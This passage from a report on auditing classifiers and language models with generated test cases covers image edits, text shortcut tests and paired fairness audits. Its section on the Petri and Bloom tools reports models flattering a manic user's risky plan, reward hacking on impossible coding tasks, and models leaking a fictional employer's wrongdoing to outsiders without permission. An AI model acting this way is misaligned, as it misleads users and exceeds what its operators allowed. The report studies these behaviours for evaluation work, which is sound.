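With the tailored pictures, the classifier's accuracy was 90 percent on ordinary plates and 75 percent on plates in grass. The grass lowered accuracy by 15 points, whereas comparing the first result with the ordinary plates would have suggested a drop of 88 points. Vendrow and colleagues then generated empty plates with the same learned word, and accuracy fell to 6 percent. To confirm the cause, they photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in grass, and ran the classifier on the photographs. There were too few photographs to estimate an accuracy rate, but enough to check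 whether the food or the grass made the difference.

If the auditor had compared Stable Diffusion pictures of "a plate in the grass" with Stable Diffusion pictures of "a plate", they would not have blamed the grass, because both sets would have contained empty plates. But the comparison would not have measured the effect of grass, because a classifier that is already wrong on nearly every picture can hardly get worse. Before interpreting any drop in accuracy, an auditor should therefore check that the classifier is about as accurate on the unchanged generated pictures as on real ones.

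The unintended change in this example also revealed a real weakness in the classifier. If the classifier's users photograph empty plates, the 6 percent matters more to them than the effect of grass. Tailoring the generator hid this weakness until Vendrow and colleagues asked for empty plates, because the learned word reproduces the dataset's patterns. Tailoring helps isolate one change, but it can mislead an auditor who wants to know how the classifier will do on pictures taken by other people.

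Vendrow and colleagues call their pictures counterfactual examples, but in this report's terms they are synthetic probes, compared in groups. If the plates in grass also tend to be smaller or further away, an auditor comparing the groups will attribute the effect of size or distance to the grass. The method also needs training images sorted by class, so an auditor with no labelled data can't use it.

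Generating the test pictures makes it practical to test many models on many changes. Vendrow and colleagues compared the accuracy of many ImageNet models on ordinary generated pictures with their accuracy on pictures generated with one of 23 changes. Putting objects in water lowered accuracy by about as much, on average, as putting them under studio lighting. But models that were better on ordinary pictures were also clearly better on pictures in water, and only slightly better under studio lighting. Choosing the model with the best overall score would therefore help a buyer worried about lighting less than one worried about water.

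### Editing the photograph itself

The auditor has to start from a photograph to keep the same plate, table and camera angle. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates the editing of photographs for a whole test set. A language model proposes the changes, so LANCE doesn't need the list of attributes that Luo and colleagues' method requires.

LANCE first uses a captioning model to describe each photograph in at least 20 words. A language model then changes one element of the caption, which can be the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the type of image (for example, from a photograph to a painting). Prabhu and colleagues trained this small language model on about 600 example edits written by GPT-3.5. A text filter removes edits that hardly change the meaning and edits that change the correct label, such as from "dog" to "cat".

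To make the image match the new caption, LANCE first works backwards from the photograph to find noise from which Stable Diffusion can reproduce it almost exactly. It then regenerates the image from that noise with the new caption, while reusing some of the original's attention maps, which record how parts of the image relate to one another and to the words. Reusing the maps for more of the process preserves more of the photograph. A new background needs less reuse than a new colour, so LANCE tries several settings.

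CLIP helps filter the results. The system checks whether the difference between the encodings of the two images points in a similar direction to the difference between the encodings of the two captions. It also requires the new picture to match the new caption better than the old one. Finally, it compares the target model's accuracy on the remaining pictures with its accuracy on the originals.

Prabhu and colleagues tested LANCE on 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on context, starting from 50 validation photographs per class. The table gives accuracy in percent for four models.

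| Model | Original photographs | Reconstructed without an edit | One word changed at random | LANCE edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 50.1 | 48.3 |

As a control, the reconstructed pictures went through the same process with the caption unchanged, and no model's accuracy moved by more than 0.4 points. Passing a photograph through the generator therefore does not cause the drop. This control can't rule out damage from the editing itself, because only an edit forces the generator to depart from the original. A standard measure of how much a set of images differs from the real ones rose from 13.6 for the reconstructions to 55.4 for the edits. Some of that increase comes from the intended changes, but the measure doesn't show how much.

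Fifteen people also examined 50 of the edited pictures. On a five-point scale, they gave an average of 4.2 for realism, 4.5 for leaving unrelated content alone and 3.7 for carrying out the requested edit. They judged the original label still plausible for 95 percent of the pictures. Prabhu and colleagues consider the remaining errors too rare to matter much, but the drops they measure are also small. If ResNet-50's answers were newly marked wrong on all of the other 5 percent, those pictures would account for most of its drop of just under six points. One edit replaced a typewriter with a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar", so a classifier would be right not to find a space bar in the result.

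The comparison between types of edit has a similar problem. Background edits affected the models' confidence most, but they also scored lowest for following the caption, at 3.3 out of 5, because the editor sometimes altered the wrong region. Other edits introduced stereotypes. When the caption changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender.

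The individual findings are more useful than the averages. ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but not the same scene with schnauzers. When Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar edits, they found that the model relied on breed more widely. An ordinary test set would be unlikely to reveal this reliance, since few people photograph schnauzers pulling sleds.

LANCE edits photographs from a labelled test set, and each edited picture keeps the label of the original. It therefore extends a curated set rather than replacing it. With 50 labelled photographs of dog sleds, an auditor can use LANCE to run many more tests on dog sleds, but it cannot produce those tests without labelled photographs to edit.

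### Faster tests that give up the photograph

Working backwards from each photograph is slow. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) reports 19.35 minutes per image for LANCE, compared with 1.68 minutes for three rounds of its own method. For image classification, this method takes only the label from the source photograph. It starts from a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly", uses a language model to add something to it, discards implausible wording, and generates a new picture. An object detector checks that the picture contains a dragonfly. The method then picks the picture on which a stand-in classifier does worst and adds to its caption again. By the third round, the dragonfly may be perched on a porcelain teacup in front of a pond, surrounded by tiny planets.

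Image classification accuracy fell by about 45 percent. Sivakumar and colleagues also tested pictures made from the plain captions, and accuracy on those stayed about the same or rose. That is good evidence that generated pictures are not hard for these classifiers in general. But the result is an average over many classes, so a class with the plate problem could easily go unnoticed.

The detector is a weaker safeguard. People checked 699 pictures generated without it and found that it would have passed 79 that lacked the object, at least 13 percent of all the pictures it would have passed. Searching for difficult pictures can make this worse, because the stand-in classifier is likely to do worst on a picture with no dragonfly. If eight candidates pass the detector and each has a 13 percent chance of lacking the object, the chance that at least one lacks it is about two in three.

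Scores also depended on which generator made the pictures. After one round, four ImageNet classifiers averaged 77.0 percent on pictures from SDXL and 61.3 percent on pictures from PixArt-Σ. An auditor can use this method to find hard scenes quickly, but it is poorly suited to measuring the effect of grass because the pictures have no matched originals and, after the first round, contain several changes at once.

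### Building the scene in 3D

A simulator gives the auditor much tighter control because it computes a picture from explicit settings for the object, its position, the camera and the light. The auditor can change one setting and leave the rest unchanged. In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) placed 92 models of everyday objects in a virtual kitchen under 27 kinds of lighting. They produced 272,000 images, varying the object's rotation and size, the camera's position, and how much another object blocked the view.

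Classifiers trained on photographs may do badly on rendered pictures whatever the setting. Ruiz and colleagues therefore chose an easy reference view for each test and calculated

C(θ) = (scenes classified correctly in both the reference view and view θ) / (scenes classified correctly in the reference view)

If a model recognises 80 objects in the reference view and 60 of them from directly above, its score for the view from above is 75 percent. Objects it never recognised in the simulator do not count. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but a model that recognises fewer objects in the reference view may be scored only on the easier ones.

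The tests compared ConvNeXt and Swin, two families of image classifier with similar sizes and accuracy on ImageNet. On average, ConvNeXt handled unusual angles and small objects better, while Swin was slightly better when something blocked the view. Even the best model kept only about 73 percent of its correct answers when the camera looked straight down.

Exact control over a scene can separate the effects of viewpoint and lighting, which a text prompt such as "seen from behind" could not do. Moving the camera around an object can also change the lighting in the picture, because the camera may end up facing a window. Ruiz and colleagues moved the camera in one test, then turned the object in a second test while keeping the camera and lights still. ConvNeXt's advantage was smaller in the second test, which suggests that part of its advantage in the first came from handling the light better.

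Even in a simulator, changing one feature of an image can change others. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, rendered a coffee mug in 408 surroundings and found that an ImageNet classifier did best with skies and fields behind it and worst indoors and in cities, even though mugs are usually indoors. This was probably because of clutter, since accuracy was lower on backgrounds with more edges. Moving the mug indoors had changed the amount of visual detail as well as the type of place.

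3DB also lets an auditor test ideas that would be tedious to check with photographs. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that accuracy fell when the inside of the mug was visible, and suspected that the classifier relied on coffee being there. They rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier's label stayed the same across all the mixtures at only 20.7 percent of the viewpoints. It was most likely to label the mug "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. One person went from the idea to the result in less than a day.

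Leclerc and colleagues also checked their simulator against physical scenes. They set up a real room for which they had a 3D model and collected objects that matched their virtual ones. For each object, they chose five renderings that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, recreated the scenes using a phone app to line everything up, and photographed them. The classifier's success or failure on the photograph matched its result on the rendering 85 percent of the time. Chance agreement would have been about 50 percent, because half of the renderings were chosen as failures. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as hammers and drills, whose reflections are hard to model.

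Ruiz and colleagues had no matching physical scenes. Their only comparison with photographs used real ImageNet images with patches blanked out. Swin also did better on these, especially when they removed a lot of the picture.

The 85 percent figure measures whether particular failures are real, and is little help in estimating how often the classifier fails. In simple poses on a white background, the classifier recognised the virtual bowl 17.5 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for ImageNet's photographs of bowls. It recognised the virtual lemon 100 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the photographs of lemons. A single 3D model can't represent every bowl. Good models are also scarce. Ruiz and colleagues found only 99 usable objects in their simulator's library that matched ImageNet's classes, and rejected seven of them. Simulation therefore suits questions about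 angle, distance and light, for objects that somebody has already modelled. For medical scans, *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) instead uses generators built on a causal model.

### What newer editors have improved

Image-editing models released in 2025 and 2026 have made it much easier to change a real photograph. An auditor can supply the photograph and an instruction such as "put the plate on grass", without the captions and reconstruction that LANCE uses. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) introduced one such editor and tested it on 1,026 image-prompt pairs based on real uses that people had contributed. Developers also measure unintended changes more directly. In *GEditBench v2* (2026), an automated judge compares how well two editors preserve everything outside the region that the instruction refers to.

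Image editors still make unintended changes. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) shows edits that altered a fox and a woman's appearance although the instructions concerned neither. Methods that restrain the editor can also make it follow instructions less well. One lowered the instruction-following score of Qwen-Image-Edit, a recent editor, by 3.49 points, although the paper's own method avoided this loss. According to *Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing* (2026), the open version of FLUX.1 Kontext tends to rely too heavily on keywords in the instruction and lose the context of the original image. *Seeing the Edit* (2026) compared Qwen-Image-Edit with Google's Nano Banana on the same photographs and found that Qwen followed instructions equally closely but regenerated the whole scene for a few prompts. Small errors can also accumulate over a long series of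 edits. *Agent Banana* (2026) addresses this risk by editing separate layers of the picture and letting the user undo a step.

These image editors are already good enough for some audits if the auditor checks each edit. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to explain their answers about real images, then changed something the explanation mentioned. One model identified a racket and gave its strings as the reason. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still mentioned the strings.

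The software outlines the object that should change and accepts the edit if more than 10 percent of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30 percent of those outside it have changed. It retries a failed edit once, which fixes about a fifth of the failures, and excludes the rest. The limit outside the outline is loose, since an accepted edit may have altered a quarter of the background. Even so, the choice of editor made little difference to the result. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.61 out of 1 for consistency when Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image made the edits and 0.60 when FLUX.2 Max did. Replacing the language model that chose the edits and judged the answers had a larger effect, lowering the scores to 0.53 and 0.54.

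Auditors can now also use general-purpose editors on medical images, which previously required specially trained generators. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) describes using Nano Banana to remove side markers and other labels from chest X-rays and to add a small calcified spot to normal ones. Either edit can show whether a pneumonia classifier reacts to something other than pneumonia, but a clinician must judge whether the edited X-ray is still medically plausible.

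Every editor makes some unintended changes, so the auditor also needs to know how much the target model reacts to editing itself. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, borrows the placebo from medicine. To test whether a new type of background matters, such as grass instead of a tabletop, the auditor also replaces the original background with another of the same type, such as a different tabletop. This placebo picture has gone through the same kind of edit as the picture with grass, so it controls for side effects that LANCE's unedited reconstructions can't reveal. If accuracy falls by 12 points with grass and by 9 with a different tabletop, only about three points of the drop can be attributed to the grass.

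## Generating test cases for language models and text classifiers

An auditor who swaps one word in a sentence knows that every other character has stayed the same, which no image editor can guarantee. But a single word can reverse the meaning. Changing "I loved the flight" to "I missed the flight" changes the correct sentiment label from positive to negative, so a classifier should change its answer. The main difficulty with text is therefore preserving the label. Auditors first used generators to fill blanks in templates, then to rewrite real texts, and most recently to invent whole conversations.

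### Templates and hand-made edits

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing text models one ability at a time. To test whether a sentiment classifier handles negation, the auditor replaces the negation, verb and noun in a sentence such as "I didn't love the food" with blanks. Filling the blanks with ten negations, ten positive verbs and twenty nouns gives 2,000 sentences. All are negative, so nobody has to label them individually. Google's commercial sentiment service failed on 76.4 percent of the sentences made from this template.

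Those sentences are synthetic probes, but CheckList also makes counterfactual test cases by swapping names and places in real texts. Ribeiro and colleagues changed places in tweets addressed to airlines, for example from Cuba to Canada. Google's service failed 20.8 percent of these tests by changing its prediction, and Microsoft's failed 7.0 percent. The tweets needed no labels, because the test only compares two predictions. As with ZOOM's flip resistance, a classifier that gave every tweet the same answer would therefore pass.

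People still had to choose which abilities to test, write the templates and supply the words. A language model could suggest words for a blank, but its suggestions for the verb in "I really ... the flight" included both "enjoyed" and "regret", so the user had to separate the positive verbs from the negative ones.

A model can also fail by keeping the same answer when the correct answer has changed. To test for this, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the experts who build a dataset also edit some of its test items by hand, usually so that the correct answer changes. For example, changing "gags are copious" to "gags are hilarious", along with a few similar edits, turned a negative film review into a positive one. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Under the strictest scoring, a model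 gets credit only if it answers every version correctly. Models scored up to 25 percent lower on the edited items than on the original test sets.

Writing roughly 1,000 items took about a person-week. Gardner and colleagues doubted that software could do it, because a program that can rewrite a text so that its correct answer changes usually has to be able to do the task already. Language models can now do many of these tasks. Gardner and colleagues also warned that finding no failures doesn't show that there are none, which still applies to contrast sets and to searches for image failures.

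Polyjuice, a generator from 2021, automated the editing but not the labelling. Its developers fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on pairs of original and edited sentences. The user chooses a type of edit, and can also blank out the words to replace. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight types, including negation, insertion, deletion and shuffling. Deleting a phrase may or may not change the correct answer, so people still had to label the results, as *AutoCAD* (2022) points out. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) tried Polyjuice on references to sensitive attributes. Getting one usable result for each text took 16 candidates, and up to five more rounds when none was valid.

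### Testing a suspected shortcut

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) automated the whole process for text classifiers, from suspecting a weakness to testing for it. In its main example, a classifier must decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, contradicting sentences contain words such as "never" and "not" unusually often, so a classifier can do well by answering "contradiction" whenever it finds one of them. This is a shortcut, a surface pattern that predicts the right answer in the data without being a reason for it.

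UNMASK first has GPT-4o read training examples without their labels and propose patterns that might act as shortcuts. Each pattern is a short computer rule, such as one that returns "true" if the second sentence contains "never", "no" or "not". Because the rules are code, UNMASK can apply them to thousands of examples and get the same results every time. Of 625 proposed patterns, 172 remained after it removed duplicates and faulty rules. UNMASK then used the labels to test which patterns correlated with a particular answer, repeated the test on data it had set aside, and kept the ten highest-scoring patterns.

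A pattern in the data doesn't prove that the classifier uses it. UNMASK therefore takes examples where the pattern points to the wrong answer, such as a sentence pair that contains "never" but isn't a contradiction, and checks whether the classifier gives that wrong answer more often than usual. All ten patterns passed this check for both classifiers tested, BERT and RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava chose these small, older language models because earlier research had established which shortcuts they use.

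The next step is the counterfactual edit. GPT-4o rewrites an example so that the pattern disappears and the correct answer stays the same. The rule itself checks whether the pattern has gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the answer has survived. If an edit fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. A human reviewer found that nearly all of a sample of accepted edits had kept the correct answer. For each accepted edit, UNMASK calculates

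Δp = p(y | x′) − p(y | x)

where x is the original text, x′ is the edited text, and p(y | x) is the classifier's probability for y, the answer that the pattern favours. If the average falls by more than three percentage points and a paired statistical test gives a p-value below 0.01, UNMASK counts the shortcut as confirmed.

UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs of each classifier. The table shows five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the favoured answer with and without the pattern, so a value of 1 means no association.

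| Pattern | Favoured answer | Odds ratio | Average Δp, in points | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| The second sentence contains a negation word | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "And" or "but" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT only |
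| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The last pattern has by far the strongest association in the data, but UNMASK did not confirm it on either classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the classifiers don't use it. The evidence for this is weak because the pattern is so rare that they had only 27 edited examples. They calculate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. The average drop was also larger than for two of the patterns confirmed on BERT. An auditor could get more examples by adding the pattern to texts that lack it, as well as removing it from texts that have it.

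The size of each effect is also uncertain. In one published example, the original sentence says that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style. GPT-4o changed this to say that the temples cannot use the form because the style is unknown. This edit removed four of the ten patterns at once, so the measured drop is at most an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. But "cannot" is not on the rule's list of negation words, so the edited sentence counts as free of negation when it isn't. If BERT treats "cannot" like "not", the test underestimates its reliance on negation.

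For sentiment classifiers, UNMASK found patterns such as "awful" in negative reviews. It could test five of these patterns on one dataset and eight on another, and it confirmed none. This is a useful check against false alarms because words like "awful" are part of what makes a review negative. An edit that removes such a word while keeping the review negative presumably has to replace it with something similar.

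The results for toxic comments are harder to interpret. UNMASK confirmed all ten patterns on both classifiers when it removed each one along with any others present. Edits that removed religious terms lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by an average of 43 points, and edits that removed insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67. Mentioning a religion shouldn't make a comment count as toxic, but insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "awful" is part of what makes a review negative. The larger drop may therefore partly reflect correct classification.

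Ravuru and Srivastava then used the ten rules to retrain BERT on balanced groups of real comments. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight groups of people. In the worst of these 16 categories, accuracy rose from 59.0 to about 71 percent, while average accuracy fell by one or two points. An earlier study had reached 70.1 percent using hand-labelled groups. The patterns therefore matter for real comments as well as edited ones. Leaving out one pattern that failed a stricter version of the edit test added about a point, well within the variation between training runs.

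A full run of UNMASK on MNLI cost less than $10 in language model fees. It needed no curated test set but did need labelled training data containing the patterns. UNMASK also can't detect a shortcut that nobody can write as a simple rule, such as reliance on tone or topic.

### Two applications that differ in one signal

Fairness audits use the same kind of comparison when the suspected shortcut is a person's race or sex, as in the experiment with John's and Jennifer's résumés. With a language model, the auditor can submit both versions of thousands of applications. The auditor doesn't need to know which applicants deserve the job, only that their race or sex shouldn't affect the decision.

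Suppose a company uses a model to decide which applicants to shortlist. An auditor takes 1,000 applications and makes two versions of each. Version A has a name common among white applicants, version B has a name common among Black applicants, and the rest is identical. These invented results count the pairs:

| | B shortlisted | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A shortlisted | 255 | 45 |
| A rejected | 15 | 685 |

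The model shortlists 300 of the A versions and 270 of the B versions, so the selection rates are 30 and 27 percent. The difference of three points comes entirely from the 60 pairs in which the two decisions differ:

(45 − 15) / 1,000 = 3.0 percentage points

The standard error, which measures how much this difference would typically vary from one sample of applications to another, is

√(45 + 15 − (45 − 15)² / 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.77 percentage points

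The 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 1.5 to 4.5 points, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the model favours the A names.

Now suppose the auditor had used 1,000 applicants with A names and 1,000 different applicants with B names, and found the same 30 and 27 percent. The standard error would be

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.27 × 0.73 / 1,000) = 2.02 percentage points

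and the interval would run from −1 to 7 points, which includes no difference at all. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the applicants' qualifications, because one group might happen to contain more strong candidates. In the paired audit, a strong candidate is shortlisted twice and a weak one rejected twice, and neither affects the difference. To match its precision, the unpaired audit would need about 6,900 applications in each group.

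The 15 pairs that went the other way suggest that individual decisions can change for reasons other than race. A language model may give different answers if the auditor submits the same application twice. The placebo that Alavi uses for images also works here. If swapping one white-associated name for another changes 4 percent of decisions, most of the 6 percent that changed in this example may have little to do with race. The three-point difference in selection rates is better evidence, because random changes should go in each direction about equally often.

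The main objection to these audits is that a name signals more than race or sex. "Dorothy" and "Jason" differ in sex, but "Dorothy" also sounds decades older. If the Black-associated names in the audit are more common in poorer families, the model may be reacting to class. Auditors usually respond by using many names in each group, matching them by typical birth year and family background, and keeping details such as graduation year and address the same. They can also compare names that differ in class but not in race. Using many names also helps statistically, because with one name per group, even a million pairs would show only how the model treats those two names.

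Matching names can't remove every association other than race, but the auditor can still report that the model treats these names differently, without claiming that race alone is the reason. Neither class nor age makes somebody better qualified, so if the model rejects an applicant because of a name, the decision is wrong whichever association caused it. If real applicants' names signal class, a test with class-matched names may even underestimate the disadvantage they face.

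Another way to avoid the objection is to leave names out. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*. They used a language model to write 4,019 freelancer profiles, then created "twins" for 669 of them that differed only in gendered wording, such as pronouns and the masculine or feminine form of a job title. They tested 11 models that rank profiles by how well they fit a project, comparing the ranks of each profile and its twin against the same competitors.

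In English and Dutch, the average change was less than one position. In French, one model, E5 (base), moved profiles by an average of 525 positions, almost always in favour of the masculine version. Most of these moves were far below the part of the list a recruiter would read, but when at least one version of a profile made the top ten, both did only 20 percent of the time.

An auditor needs to check both the size and the direction of such effects. Arctic Embed (m) moved French profiles by 162 positions on average, but the upward and downward moves nearly cancelled out, so the model was unstable without consistently favouring either gender. In English, E5 (base) favoured the masculine version almost as consistently as in French, but by less than half a position, which hardly matters. The Dutch result may reflect how little the edits changed, since professional Dutch often uses the same job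 title for men and women. Jouanneau and colleagues also warn that a good score on their test doesn't mean a model is fair, because names, career gaps and other indirect signals could still affect its rankings.

### Scenarios written by an auditing model

Some behaviours don't show up in a single text. To find out whether a chatbot will encourage a user's delusions, or whether a model with access to company email will leak documents, the auditor needs a conversation or a working environment. In October 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Petri, a tool that uses another language model to create both. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software.

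A person writes a seed instruction describing what to test in ordinary language. An auditing model then plans a scenario, writes the target model's initial instructions, and plays the user. If the scenario needs tools, such as a file search or an email account, the auditing model describes them to the target and makes up their results instead of running real software. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it. Anthropic's first trial used 111 seed instructions on 14 models. The default set now has more than 170, each allowing up to 30 turns of conversation.

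Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* illustrates the process with a seed about a user at the start of a manic episode. Writing as the user, the auditing model says they have been awake for two days and want to empty their savings and drive to Nevada that night. If the target advises the user to talk to someone they trust first, the auditing model can return the conversation to an earlier point and try again. Only the auditing model remembers the first attempt, and this time it might leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip.

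The judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as sycophancy, which here means going along with the user's plan, and cites the messages that support each score. It also scores the audit itself, for example on whether the auditing model carried out a valid scenario or got stuck in a loop. Meridian Labs advises checking the audit's scores before trusting the others.

Most of these scenarios are synthetic probes with no matched original, so they can show that a behaviour occurs but not what caused it. In the Nevada example, the second attempt left out the savings and also made the trip sound more harmless, so either change could explain a different response. The softer request may also give less reason for concern, in which case helping would be a smaller mistake. Because the auditing model can keep trying until something works, the share of audits that succeed is a poor measure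 of how often the behaviour would occur without repeated attempts.

Anthropic released a second tool, Bloom, to measure how often a behaviour occurs (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). It works in four stages. A model studies a description of the behaviour, then invents many scenarios that might provoke it. An auditing model acts out each scenario without going back to try again, and a judge scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. In their examples, Gupta and colleagues used 100 conversations for each measurement and repeated it three times. Petri now includes Bloom, which writes Petri's seed instructions and a scoring guide.

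An elicitation rate of 20 percent means that the behaviour appeared in a fifth of the scenarios that Bloom generated to provoke it. It doesn't measure how often users would encounter the behaviour, and Gupta and colleagues say that they generally don't know the true rate of any behaviour. They instead tested whether Bloom could detect ten unusual behaviours that they had planted in models with secret instructions. In nine cases, Bloom distinguished the instructed models from the same models without the instructions. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

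They also scored 40 transcripts by hand. The scores from the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 means an identical order. This is good agreement, but they had refined the judge's instructions partly by looking at Opus 4.1's mistakes.

The choice of auditing model can greatly change the result. In one test, a model was instructed to become steadily more cheerful during a conversation. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the auditor, the instructed model scored about six points higher than the ordinary one, but with GPT-5 acting out the same scenarios, the difference was only one point. An auditor who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the behaviour was almost absent.

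Scores also depend on the information given to the auditing model. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to test for reward hacking, which in this study meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. With one combination of auditing model and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10 when the auditing model was given transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related test. A summary of that test alone produced most of the increase. With another combination, giving the auditing model some real software code as inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. As with the steered image generators, the score therefore reflects the whole set-up, not just the target. Whether such scores match behaviour in real use is a separate question, which includes whether the target recognises the test.

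To find the cause of a behaviour, an auditor still needs to compare matched scenarios. Anthropic did this after tests with Petri showed models reporting their fictional employers' wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. It changed one feature of the scenario at a time and tested seven models. Reporting usually became much rarer when the instructions no longer told the model to act independently. It also became less common when the company's leaders were not involved or the wrongdoing was harmless. But some models still tried to report companies for putting sugar in candy, which suggests that they were partly following the pattern of a familiar story.

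Bloom can also vary a scenario. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes options that change a minor detail, such as the user's name, or make the request more emotional. Five scenarios with both variations give 15 conversations. These versions are closer to counterfactual test cases, but the auditing model still responds to the target's replies, so two conversations can differ for reasons unrelated to the change. For an exact comparison, the auditor can fix the wording and limit the test to a single question and answer. Even then, one run of each version isn't enough. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the same scenarios five times, scores varied most for those that only sometimes provoked the behaviour. A small edit is also most likely to appear to make a difference in these scenarios.

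## Checking generated cases before counting failures

Suppose an auditor uses an image editor to turn the eyes green in 1,000 photographs of dogs, and the target model then answers "cat" for 120 of them. Some of those answers are errors. Others may come from pictures where the editor made the animal look like a cat, left the eyes brown or smeared the fur. Until somebody checks the pictures, 120 is only the number of times the model and the labels disagree, and either could be wrong.

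The auditor can first check for faults that make a single case useless, then for faults that show up only in the set as a whole.

| Check | How to run it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer is unchanged | People or a separate model label the edited case without seeing the original label | The new label differs from the old one |
| The requested change is present | Code, a detector or a person looks for it | The eyes are still brown |
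| Nothing else has changed | Compare the two versions outside the edited area, and run control edits | The target model also changes its answer after an edit that shouldn't matter |
| The case is plausible | People try to tell generated cases from real ones, and experts judge specialised material | Reviewers spot the generated cases easily, or the cases all look alike |
| The set still covers what it should | Count the remaining cases for each class and attribute | Some classes have lost most of their cases |

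For the second check, code is more reliable than a language model if the auditor can write the change as a rule. Ravuru and Srivastava compared the two on ten test patterns. Qwen3-32B, the judge in their UNMASK system, agreed with the code 93.9 percent of the time, but only 84.8 percent when a pattern combined conditions or involved a negation. A smaller model, Gemini Flash Lite, agreed with the code 58.2 percent of the time on those harder patterns.

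The last check matters because filters don't remove cases at random. Vendrow and colleagues' filters passed 92.6 percent of the ImageNet* pictures generated without any special change, 43.3 percent of those with yellow objects, and 33.0 percent of those in embroidery. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 percent of pictures that show an object clearly and 60 percent of those that partly hide it. On a set with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 75 percent. If a filter passes 90 percent of the clear pictures and 40 percent of the others, the same classifier's accuracy rises to about 81 percent.

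### Two controls for side effects

Since nobody can list everything that an editor might change by accident, the auditor can measure how much these changes affect the target model.

One control, also used in LANCE, is to regenerate the picture without an edit. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) does this by skipping only the step that would alter the attribute. If the target model's accuracy is 94 percent on the photographs and 92 percent on the regenerated copies, regeneration alone lowers accuracy by two points, which the auditor can subtract from the drop after a real edit.

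Some image editors can't return a faithful copy when asked to change nothing. Many diffusion models use guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt, so asking for brown eyes on a dog that already has them may make the eyes browner. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) leaves out the measure that uses such no-change requests as a control because it is "ill-defined" for guided models.

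The second control is Alavi's placebo, an irrelevant edit that also captures damage done by the editing itself. In the eye-color test, the placebo could change the eyes to a lighter brown. Suppose accuracy is 89 percent after the placebo edit and 81 percent after the green one. Of the 13 points lost relative to the original photographs, regeneration accounts for two and editing for three, which leaves eight for the green eyes.

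The placebo should alter about as much of the picture as the real edit, and by a similar amount. If it is too small, some of the editor's damage will count as an effect of green eyes, and if it is too large, the auditor will subtract too much. Using several placebos is safer, since the target model may turn out to be sensitive to one of them. The subtraction assumes that the different kinds of damage add up. This assumption fails when accuracy is already close to zero before the real edit, as it was with the empty plates.

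For text, the same language model can rewrite a passage while leaving the suspected pattern in place. UNMASK's sentiment tests, which replaced words such as "awful", did nearly this. Ravuru and Srivastava found that these rewrites lowered BERT's probability for the original answer by an average of 0.26 points on one dataset and 0.67 on the other. Tests of the shortcuts confirmed on sentence pairs lowered it by about 7 to 15 points, so rewriting alone probably explains little of that drop, although the two results come from different tasks.

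### Measuring the quality of edited images

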